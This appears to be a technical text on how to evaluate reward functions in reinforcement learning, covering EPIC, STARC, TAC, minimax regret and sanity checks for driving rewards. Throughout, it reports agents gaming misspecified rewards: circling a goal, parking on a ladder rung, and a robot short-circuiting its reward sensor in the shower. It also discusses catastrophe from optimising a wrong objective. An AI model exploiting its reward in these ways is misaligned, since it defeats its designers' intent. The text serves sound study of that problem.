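*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers the strongest possible optimiser, an agent that knows the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected specified reward. It compares that policy's expected true reward with two baselines. The first is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information, such as that of a robot with an untrained network, which mostly falls over and does little harm. The second is the expected true reward when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal unrelated to what people want. The paper assumes that the second baseline is much lower than the first, and calls a result catastrophic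 if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

The main theorem gives the least information that a specified reward must carry about the true one if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V₀)

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. V₀ is the true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are V† and V₀. If V† is 0.5 and V₀ is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The designer then needs at least 40 bits when p is one in ten, and 4 billion when p is one in a billion. The requirement scales with 1/p because a safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the reward function has to rank many alternatives correctly.

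The proof requires the designer to fix the specified reward in advance, without adapting it to the environment. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Real preferences are correlated, since someone who dislikes a 30-minute trip will dislike a 31-minute trip about as much. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share one value, but the groups must still be independent of each other. Experiments with linear rewards violate the independence assumption completely, because the same five weights determine the true reward of every trajectory.

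The theorem therefore shows that, under these conditions, safety requires more information when any particular outcome is less likely to be attainable. It doesn't show that any existing reward function would lead to catastrophe. The paper argues that the amount of information required would be prohibitive for a coding agent that runs a company's software, based on guesses that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that there would be millions or billions of outcomes.

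Another theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation. If uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward, then some specified reward, combined with some limited amount of optimisation, will beat the best uninformed policy, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding that amount.

### Checking the optimiser

An experimenter can reserve some optimisers for testing, just as they can reserve some environments. The designer tunes the reward function with one algorithm, and the experimenter scores it with others, including an exact planner wherever the environment is small enough. A flawed reward function may have low regret under a single learner only because that learner failed to find the bad behaviour it rewards, like the navigation program that never looked at the city centre. If a learner also has high regret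 when it optimises w* itself, the experimenter should fix the learner before judging the designer.

Each combination of reward function and optimiser also needs several runs with different random seeds. Booth and colleagues singled out one reward function because it did so much better with DDQN than with another algorithm. It averaged 232,055 over ten DDQN runs, but about 139,000 over 30 more. An unusually high or low score is partly luck, so the experimenter should repeat the test with new seeds and report the new figure.

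The experimenter should plot both the true and the specified reward against effort, such as training steps, planning depth or the number of answers sampled. The runs should continue well after the specified reward seems to have levelled off, because the true reward may fall late. For comparing different optimisers, plotting true reward against specified reward works better, since a training step in one algorithm has no equivalent in another. The experimenter should mark the peak of the true reward but report the regret at a stopping point chosen without looking at the true reward, because a designer who can't see w* wouldn't know to stop at the peak.

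## Comparing reward functions without computing the best behaviour

Testing every reward function with several optimisers and random seeds takes a lot of compute. Muslimani and colleagues trained 55 agents to score the reward functions of just 11 people. In long tasks with continuous states, finding an optimal policy may be impossible. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need less compute. Some measure the distance between the specified and true reward functions, and others check whether both rank a sample of trajectories in the same order. None of these tests measures regret, but some give an upper bound on it.

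### Different formulas, same behaviour

Subtracting one set of weights from another is a poor test, since multiplying every weight by ten changed the numbers a lot but left the car's route unchanged. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a small difference can also mislead. If one designer multiplies the true reward by 0.001 and another by −0.001, the two reward functions are almost identical numerically but rank all behaviour in opposite orders.

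A designer can also change a reward function without changing the best behaviour by adding potential shaping. This gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the car starts ten kilometres from its destination, γ is 1, and the potential is minus the distance left. The car gains a point for every kilometre closer and loses one for every kilometre further away. Every route gains ten points in total, so the three true rewards rise from −28, −30 and −37 to −18, −20 and −27, in the same order.

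The agent must lose reward for moving away from the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall a simulated cyclist that earned reward for getting closer to a goal and learned to circle it forever. If the reward had been the change in a potential, without discounting, each complete circle would have earned a total of zero.

Suppose a robot travels between a depot and a shop and earns one point for each delivery. The discount is 0.5. One designer adds a potential of 4 at the shop and 0 at the depot, and another gives a point for every step that ends at the shop.

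| Move | True reward | True reward with shaping | Reward for being at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to shop | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Stay at shop | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The shaped reward differs from the true reward by 2 points per move on average, and the shop reward by only 0.25. But the shaped reward keeps the robot making deliveries, while the shop reward makes it deliver once and then park. Starting from the depot, delivering once and parking earns a true reward of 1, when 1.33 was possible.

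### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance that ignores both scaling and shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The first step is to canonicalise each reward function, which means converting all its shaped versions to a single standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

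S and S′ stand for states drawn at random, and A for an action drawn at random. In the robot example, the true reward averages 0.5 for a random move from the depot, 0 for a random move from the shop, and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for going from depot to shop is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375.

| Move | True reward, canonical | With shaping, canonical | Being at the shop, canonical |
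|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| Depot to shop | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Shop to depot | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Stay at shop | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.5 |

The second and third steps normalise the canonical rewards and measure the distance between them. EPIC does both with the Pearson correlation ρ, which ignores scale:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 between identical canonical rewards, 0.71 between uncorrelated ones and 1 between opposite ones. The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true reward. The shop reward has a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward, which gives a distance of 0.53, so EPIC ranks the two designers correctly.

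Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1,

Regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖₂ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward function. K depends on the coverage distribution, which is the sample of moves used to compute the correlation. If either optimal policy is certain to make a given move at a particular time, and that move is a quarter of the sample, then K must be at least 4. If the sample leaves out a move that either policy makes, the bound doesn't apply.

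For the parked robot, K is 4 and the root-mean-square true reward is 0.5. The formula then bounds regret at 33.6, although no policy in this environment can have a regret above 1.33. The bound is mainly useful because it guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does.

EPIC's main attraction is that it also applies to environments nobody has tested, as long as the sample includes the moves that the optimal policies make there. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions on a small grid. If every move succeeds, both lead an agent along the same path beside a cliff, so regret in that environment would be zero. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth taking a safer path. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, so the difference is detected without a test in which the agent slips.

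The researchers also used EPIC to measure the distance between the true reward function for a maze and four learned ones. Under random exploration, two were close to the true reward, at 0.036 and 0.069, and agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, against −5.2 for the true reward. The other two were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31. These last two also did badly after the researchers moved the maze's wall. The results are encouraging, but a comparison of two good reward functions and two bad ones doesn't show that EPIC can separate rewards of similar quality.

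### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object to the form of EPIC's bound because shaping can make a reward function's values much larger without giving the agent more to gain or lose. If the shaped reward in the robot example were the true one, ‖R‖₂ and the bound would both be more than five times as large, but the behaviour and regret would be the same. They prefer to compare the loss with the range between the best and worst policies, as proportional regret does.

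Their distances, called STARC metrics, follow the same three steps. Canonicalising now removes a further difference that doesn't affect behaviour. If an action has a one-in-ten chance of success, paying 10 points for success and paying 1 point for every attempt have the same expected reward. EPIC can treat these as different, whereas STARC treats them as the same. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute

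c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected future reward of that fixed policy starting from s. Estimating V takes some computation, but no search for the best policy.

For the robot, random movement has a value of 0.75 from the depot and 0.25 from the shop. Going from depot to shop therefore gets 1 − 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375, the same as under EPIC. The other entries match too, because the environment is deterministic.

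To normalise, the experimenter treats each canonical reward function as a vector and divides it by its length, then finally measures the straight-line distance between the results. For the shop reward and the true reward, this distance is 1.05, exactly twice the EPIC distance. STARC also allows other measures of length and distance.

Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound for a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions. Let d be the distance between the true and specified rewards, and consider any two policies where the specified reward scores the second at least as high as the first. Switching from the first to the second then loses at most

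U · (V* − V^min) · d

of true reward, where V* − V^min is the range used in proportional regret. The lower bound is that for some such pair, the loss is at least L · (V* − V^min) · d. The constants U and L depend on the environment but not on the two reward functions.

A small distance therefore guarantees low proportional regret, but a large distance guarantees only that the specified reward ranks some pair of policies badly, and the optimiser may choose neither. In the car trip, an exact optimiser using the weights (−2, −1, −5) chooses the motorway and has zero regret. But those weights misrank a policy that takes the motorway three times in four and the city centre otherwise. Its true reward is −30.25, slightly worse than the ring road's −30, while its specified reward is −58.25, better than the ring road's −60. Mistakes like this make the distance positive, but they don't affect the exact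 optimiser's choice.

Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC's lower bound is consistent with this, because the range V* − V^min is also zero there. But STARC must be recalculated for each new environment, while EPIC's bound can cover many at once.

*STARC* compares the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the version of STARC above. EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on moves unlike any in its training data, so *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, a distance that takes the environment's dynamics into account. DARD's correlation with regret was also only 0.78, and Skalse and colleagues note that it has no proven regret bound.

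These correlations come from random reward functions, so they may not hold for the mistakes designers make. The distances are also hard to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated arm, sampling gave a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance was 0. The reversed reward had an estimated distance of 1.71, and two others fell in between, so sampling ranked the rewards correctly even though the distances were wrong.

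### Small errors and large regret

A simpler way to check a specified reward is to calculate its average error on a data set. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible action in every state. But it also proves that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward function to reach that error and still lead to high regret. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy during training for moving too far from its starting point, as they often do with language models.

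The car trip shows why both results can be true. Suppose a reward function scores every route correctly except the city centre, which it scores at −25 instead of −37. If one in 1,000 recorded trips goes through the city centre, the average error is only 0.012. But −25 is higher than the motorway's −28, so the optimiser picks the city centre every time, with a regret of nine points.

If every route makes up at least a share p of the data, no single score can be wrong by more than the average error divided by p. An optimiser goes wrong only if the best route scores too low, the chosen route scores too high, or both. Therefore

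Regret ≤ 2 × average error / p

If p is 0.001, the average error has to be below 0.0005 to guarantee a regret below one point. The same average error gives a weaker guarantee when the least common route is rarer.

Marklund and colleagues study an error that people might easily make, which is to reward a step towards a goal as though it were part of the goal. Their example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
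|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, with a chance ε of success |
| Middle | −1 | Stay, or move to the goal |
| Goal | M | Return to the common state |

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible.

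Suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under this specified reward, always moving on earns 21 points every 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle earns 1 per step. An exact optimiser therefore stays in the middle, where the true reward is −1 per step. No policy earns less true reward, so the proportional regret is 1.

This error would be hard to detect in data from an agent that behaves well, because such an agent is in the middle state only once every 102 steps, making the average error about 0.02 points per step. The error would also be harmless if the common state were easier to leave. With ε at 1/15, an agent that always moves on earns 21 specified points every 17 steps, or 1.24 per step, which is more than it would earn by staying in the middle.

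The main theorem in Marklund and colleagues concerns specified rewards that mix the true reward with each state's value, which is the future reward expected from that state. However small the share of value, the agent stays in the middle state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, a mixture of 94% reward and 6% value is still safe, but at about 6.1% value the optimal policy becomes the worst one. The theorem applies only to this three-state environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit a highly rewarding state but can easily stay in a state that leads to it.

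In a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function gave points for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

### Preferences based on regret

A learned reward function can mix reward with value because people consider the future when they choose between two clips. The standard method ignores this. It assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends only on the rewards within each clip:

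P(1 preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

The logistic function converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Marklund and colleagues assume people also count the value of the state where each clip ends. They prove that the standard method then learns the value function, up to a constant, if each clip is a single step and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then stays in the middle for any M above about 1.01.

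*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* replaces the sum of rewards with the regret of the clip. When actions have no random effects, this is

Regret(clip) = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state under optimal behaviour. The probability of preferring clip 1 becomes logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

Suppose a walker loses one point per step and starts five steps from home. Two steps towards home and two steps away both have a reward of −2, so the standard model rates them equally, but their regrets differ. Walking towards home leaves three steps, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or zero. Walking away leaves seven steps, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4.

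The paper proves that if people chose according to regret, an unlimited number of their choices would identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The standard model doesn't guarantee this if choices contain no noise, if trajectories from the same state can have different lengths, or if each clip is only one step long.

The regret model assumes that viewers can recognise the best behaviour, which is less plausible in tasks they don't know well. It also assumes that they judge a decision by its expected results when it was made. Under this model, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, though many viewers would prefer a clip showing the win. Computing V* for each candidate reward function requires finding the best behaviour under that function, so the paper's learning algorithm uses an approximation of V*.

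### Comparing rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) doesn't require a true reward function at all. Someone who knows the task says which trajectory is better in each of several pairs, and the specified reward ranks the same pairs. Then

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the specified reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the specified reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

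Suppose the town also has two toll-free routes. The coast road takes 40 minutes with no hard braking, and the back streets take 30 minutes with three hard brakings. Their true rewards are −40 and −36. The expert ranks five pairs by the true reward, and the designer who forgot about braking uses the weights (−1, −1, 0).

| Expert's choice | Specified scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway over ring road | −26, −30 | Agree |
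| Ring road over coast road | −30, −40 | Agree |
| Back streets over coast road | −30, −40 | Agree |
| Ring road over back streets | −30, −30 | Tie |
| Ring road over city centre | −30, −25 | Disagree |

P is 3, Q is 1 and X₀ is 1, so the TAC is 2/√(5 × 4), or 0.45. A designer who counted only minutes would get the same result on every pair, and so the same TAC. But that designer's weights lead to the motorway and zero regret, while the weights that omit braking lead to the city centre and a regret of nine.

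Pairs can also include gambles, which test the sizes of the differences between rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, the 2025 paper that introduced the TAC, gives the example of a self-driving car that scores 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards put the three outcomes in a sensible order, but a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash scores 4 on average, so the car would set off rather than stay parked. Most people would rather stay parked, so asking them to compare the two options would reveal the problem.

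The paper also proves that shaping and positive rescaling leave the TAC unchanged in tasks that never end, as long as the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. In its study, practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions. They reported a workload about 1.5 times lower when they could see the TAC, and 82% preferred having it to seeing the formulas alone.

### The Lunar Lander study

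Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether the TAC also helps people write reward functions. In 2026 they asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set eight weights for Lunar Lander. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, had marked the better landing in each pair. Each time participants changed the weights, they saw the total reward of every clip. Six also saw the TAC.

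The researchers trained five agents on each person's final reward function and ran 125 test landings. The success rate was the share of landings with at least one leg on the pad.

| | With the TAC (6 people) | Without it (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average number of weight changes | 44 | 50 |

The difference in success rates has a p-value of 0.042. The reported test statistic gives this value only for a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the score makes people worse. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Reported workload was 30% lower with the TAC (p = 0.02).

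The groups are so small that one person could change the result. Five success rates can have a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 only if one is close to 1 and the other four are close to 0. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its mean would have doubled.

The group without the TAC could also use the total rewards on the screen to work out which pairs disagreed. So if the benefit is real, it comes from summarising the disagreements in a single number, not from extra information about the task. Such a summary could still be useful to somebody adjusting eight weights at once.

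Even participants with the TAC needed many attempts, so Muslimani and colleagues also developed a version that an algorithm can optimise directly. It replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in reward. In Lunar Lander and two robot tasks, reward functions learned this way did as well as or better than those from the standard method.

### What a sample of trajectories can miss

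*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the TAC as its main measure of success. In the paper's method, language models propose features for a task, and a program learns the weights from preferences between imagined trajectories, each consisting only of feature totals. The tasks include setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to people with diabetes. On one version of the insulin task, which had a realistic written description of the goal, the TAC was 0.85 for this method and 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly.

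They give two reasons for measuring TAC instead of the performance of trained policies. First, training any policy takes a lot of computation in these tasks, and finding an optimal one is intractable. Second, TAC tests how a reward function ranks good, mediocre and bad trajectories, while a trained policy shows only the behaviour the optimiser found. Two reward functions can share an optimal policy but rank the worse policies differently, which matters if the agent never reaches the optimum or if the best option later becomes unavailable.

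Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the TAC a strong measure if the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough. However, an optimiser searches all possible trajectories for the highest score, so a few overrated ones that may be missing from the sample can determine what it does. If the expert's five pairs had left out the city centre and included an easy pair instead of the tied one, the designer who forgot about braking would have had a TAC of 1 and still a regret of nine.

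Even if the sample includes an overrated trajectory, the score may barely change. The TAC in the 2026 paper uses 500 trajectories, which make 124,750 pairs. Suppose a specified reward ranks 499 of the trajectories correctly relative to each other but puts the worst one first. Only the 499 pairs containing the worst trajectory are in the wrong order, so the TAC is 0.992, even though an optimiser choosing from the 500 by the specified reward would pick that trajectory.

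The source of the trajectories adds to the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected theirs while training an agent on the true reward. Those trajectories show an agent getting better at the real task, and may include little of what an agent trained on the wrong reward would do.

Distances between reward functions have the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that matches the true one except near one spot in the maze, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. But its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on samples from random exploration and 0.00005 on samples from an expert, because neither visited the spot often enough. A mixture of the two gave 0.40, because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random moves then strayed from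 the goal.

An experimenter can reduce this risk by adding trajectories that score highly under the specified reward. A short training run or a simple search may find some with less compute than a full training run. If one of them has a low true reward, the specified reward has a serious fault, even if the TAC for the whole sample is still above 0.99.

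## Judging a reward function when nobody can write the true one

Someone who designs a reward function for a real task doesn't have the true weights to score trajectories with, so they can't compute regret. But they usually know something about the true reward. Alice may not be able to say exactly how much she dislikes flying overnight, but she may be sure that she wouldn't pay more than $3 to avoid it. A limit like this leaves a set of plausible true rewards, and the designer can calculate the largest regret under any of them.

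### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define this calculation in three stages. Let W be the set of plausible true weights and π a policy:

Regret(π, w) = max over π′ of [value of π′ under w] − value of π under w

Max regret(π, W) = max over w in W of Regret(π, w)

Minimax regret(W) = min over π of Max regret(π, W)

Max regret is the most that a policy could lose if the true weights are somewhere in W. Minimax regret is the lowest max regret that any policy can achieve. (Regan and Boutilier call W the feasible reward set, but they allow it to come from an expert's limits or answers to questions as well as from observed behaviour.)

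Suppose again that Alice's overnight penalty is 0, 1 or 3, and that the program is choosing between the $6 overnight flight, A, and the $8 daytime flight, B.

| Overnight penalty | True cost of A | True cost of B | Regret of buying A | Regret of buying B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The max regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so a program that minimises max regret buys A, whereas the cautious planner from the Lavaland experiment would buy B. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to such worst-case planning because it counts a policy's low score against it only if another policy would have scored higher under the same reward. If the program can choose at random, it can buy A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, which limits its expected regret to 0.67 under every penalty.

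We can also use max regret to judge a reward function that somebody has already written. Alice's formula without the overnight term leads to buying A, so its regret here is at most 1, but only if her true penalty is in the set. Adding a possible penalty of 20 to the set would raise the limit to 18. The candidates must also share a scale, as with Bayesian regret.

### Questions that shrink the set

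A designer can lower max regret by answering questions. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which ask whether a particular reward is at least some number b. For example, the program could ask Alice whether she would pay $2 to avoid flying overnight. If she says yes, only the penalty of 3 remains, and buying B has a max regret of zero. If she says no, the penalties of 0 and 1 remain, and buying A has a max regret of zero.

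A poor choice of b can leave the max regret unchanged. If the program asks about 50 cents and Alice says yes, the penalties 1 and 3 remain possible, and each flight still has a max regret of 1.

In larger problems, the program also has to choose which reward to ask about. One rule picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. A second rule multiplies each range by how often the relevant action occurs, either under the current best policy or under the policy that would beat it by the most. This avoids questions about situations that neither policy reaches.

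Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. With the second rule, max regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. Regret under the simulated user's true reward was close to zero before the fiftieth question, but it took the remaining questions to prove this. By the end, the total width of the ranges was 67.8% of its original value, compared with 15.6% under the first rule. A designer can therefore leave most rewards vague if the program asks about the few that affect its choice.

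The simulated user always answered correctly, but real people may not. They may also confuse the reward for a state with the value of what it leads to, a problem that Regan and Boutilier leave open. Computing minimax regret exactly is practical only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier's faster approximation was off by well under 10% on average, but it gives a lower bound, so on its own it can't guarantee that the loss will be small.

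Shi and Knox propose a similar procedure for the weights of a linear reward. A person compares two invented trajectories, described only by their feature totals, and the answer removes part of the feasible weight region (the set of weights consistent with every answer so far). The program chooses each pair so that the cut passes near the region's centre. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

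n log(nR/ε)

where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will accept. The paper reports no experiments, so how well people answer such questions remains untested.

Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, since every cut leaves some weights whichever answer the person gives. But this also hides mistakes. Suppose Alice's true penalty for an overnight flight is 3, and the program starts with a range of 0 to 10. If she says by mistake that she would pay $5 to avoid the flight, the range narrows to 5 to 10, which excludes the true value. Even if she answers every later question correctly, the program will settle on a penalty just above 5, and no contradiction will reveal the mistake. Repeating some early questions in different words could expose it.

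### A high-confidence bound

Max regret gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a likely one. If the designer has a posterior over true rewards, they can instead bound the regret for most of its probability. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a policy π using a set of demonstrations:

1. Compute the posterior over true rewards, given the demonstrations, and draw samples from it.
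2. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and calculate how much worse π does.
3. Sort these regrets and select one high enough in the list to serve as the bound.

The bound depends on two numbers, α and δ. The α-value at risk of π, a term from finance, is the regret that π stays within for a share α of the posterior. Because the program estimates this value from a sample, it reports an upper bound that is correct with probability 1 − δ.

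For example, let α be 0.95 and δ be 0.05. The chance that 59 independent samples all fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the largest of 59 sampled regrets is a valid bound. With more samples, the program can use a regret lower in the list and get a tighter bound.

The policy doesn't have to come from the demonstrations, so a designer could use this method to test a hand-written reward function. The posterior could also come from inverse reward design. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use the bound to ask for the information most likely to lower the value at risk.

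The guarantee depends on an accurate posterior. If the prior leaves out the true reward, or the model of the person is wrong, the true regret can be far above a correctly computed bound. The program also needs an accurate model of the environment to calculate each regret. The sorting argument assumes independent samples, but a random walk such as the Metropolis algorithm produces consecutive samples that resemble each other, so 59 of them may provide much less information than 59 independent ones.

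Even when the posterior is correct, the bound excludes the worst 1 − α of the probability. Suppose Alice's overnight penalty has a 49% chance of being 0, a 49% chance of being 1, and a 2% chance of being 20. Buying A then has a 95% value at risk of zero, even though it could lose her $18. If such a loss would be a disaster, the designer should also report max regret.

### What is impossible without information

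None of these bounds helps if any reward could be the true one. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that sees a reward signal which may be faulty. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot might suspect that reading and bake cakes instead, but the reading it gets for baking cakes could be the faulty one.

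The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. If a state's true reward is r, between 0 and 1, in one world, it is 1 − r in the other, where the sensor is faulty in a way that produces the same readings. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to the difference between the best and worst possible total rewards, so in at least one world its regret is at least half that difference. Any policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest possible regret.

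The same argument applies to Turner's proportional regret. For any policy, the proportional regrets under a reward function and its negative add up to 1. When the program can choose among flights A, B and C, buying A has a proportional regret of 0.1 under Alice's true cost, and 0.9 if she wants the most expensive flight. If both preferences are possible, no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below one half.

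This result doesn't apply to real designers because they can rule out some rewards. For example, they know that Alice doesn't want to pay more for a worse flight.

Ruling out a few absurd rewards may not be enough, however. Everitt and colleagues also construct problems where the sensor is wrong in at most two states, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and most states have a fairly high true reward. The agent still loses, on average, 1 − 1/n of the maximum reward per step, where n is the number of states in which the sensor might be wrong. With ten such states, it loses 0.9 of the maximum. An agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward can do as badly as one that maximises them, because it settles on the state that looks best and cannot check it any other way.

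The agent fails because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state. In the shower, the only reading it gets is the one the shower has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward if it can move between all the states and get a report on each one from somewhere known to be reliable. It can also learn the true reward by majority vote if it gets reports on each state from more than 2q places, at most q of which are faulty.

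Designers usually have such outside information. They can judge a video of the robot in the shower without relying on the robot's sensor, and ask colleagues to do the same. But a majority vote works only if most of the reports are right. If every reviewer overlooks the same danger, adding reviewers doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues think that errors by irrational or biased people probably need a different analysis.

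### Sanity checks on the formula

Some faults in a reward function are visible in its formula before anyone optimises it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and apply them to reward functions from 19 published papers on self-driving cars. They examine ten of the papers in detail, nine of which give enough information to score whole trips.

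One check is whether a reward function ranks two trajectories the way nearly everyone would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This can easily happen when a designer rewards progress. With one point per kilometre and a penalty of 3 for a collision, a car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip scores 2, while a parked car scores 0.

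A harder check uses gambles to find how much risk the reward function tolerates. Let p be the chance of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

The earlier self-driving reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Then p is 5/6, so the car would drive even if it crashed once for every five successful trips. If each trip is ten kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. To require at least 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to lower the reward for a crash from −50 to about −100,000.

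Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with rough estimates for human drivers. None required the car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.)

A designer might object that a huge crash penalty would teach an untrained car never to leave its parking space. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty fixed and adding a separate, temporary training reward that softens the penalty's effect at first and fades as the car improves.

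Two other checks can reveal definite faults:

- **Unsafe shaping.** The designer looks for rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of measuring its results. Knox and colleagues found these in 13 of the 19 papers. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.
- **Loopholes.** When a trained policy does something undesirable, the designer edits its trajectory just enough to remove that behaviour and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably encourages the fault.

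Knox and colleagues treat the remaining four checks as warnings. The designer asks whether the formula omits an outcome that matters, counts one outcome twice, came from trial and error, or comes without a full description of the task. All eight research groups that described their design process had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward function, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a trip.

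Checks like these can prove that a reward function is wrong but not that it is right. A reward function may correctly rank crashing below staying parked and still favour tailgating. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions, and argues that driving is too complex for anyone to check by hand whether a reward function encourages bad behaviour in some situation. As a starting point, it suggests programs that generate critical traffic scenes.

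### Violations and near misses

He and Dragan used observable checks when they tested on people their method for proposing environments. They asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write reward functions for the highway-merging task. There was no target trajectory, so the experts designed for the driving they preferred. After practicing with the features for ten minutes, they did four design rounds with each of three ways of choosing environments (for information, by difficulty or at random). He and Dragan varied the order of the methods. They report 36 reward designs but don't explain how these were divided among the experts.

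To score the results, they checked every time step of the car's trajectory against seven criteria:

- driving too fast;
- driving too slowly, or backwards;
- braking, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard;
- hitting another car;
- hitting an obstacle;
- leaving the road;
- entering the wrong lane while merging.

The total number of violations in deployment environments was lowest when the program had chosen the design environments to be informative. The experts never optimised this count directly, so it is fairly good evidence that the method led to better driving.

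The count is a poor measure of severity, though, because every violation adds one point per time step. Three steps slightly above the speed limit count for more than one step in collision. Also, not every violation is a mistake. A car may be right to brake uncomfortably hard when it comes upon an accident, which is one reason He and Dragan left the criteria out of the reward function.
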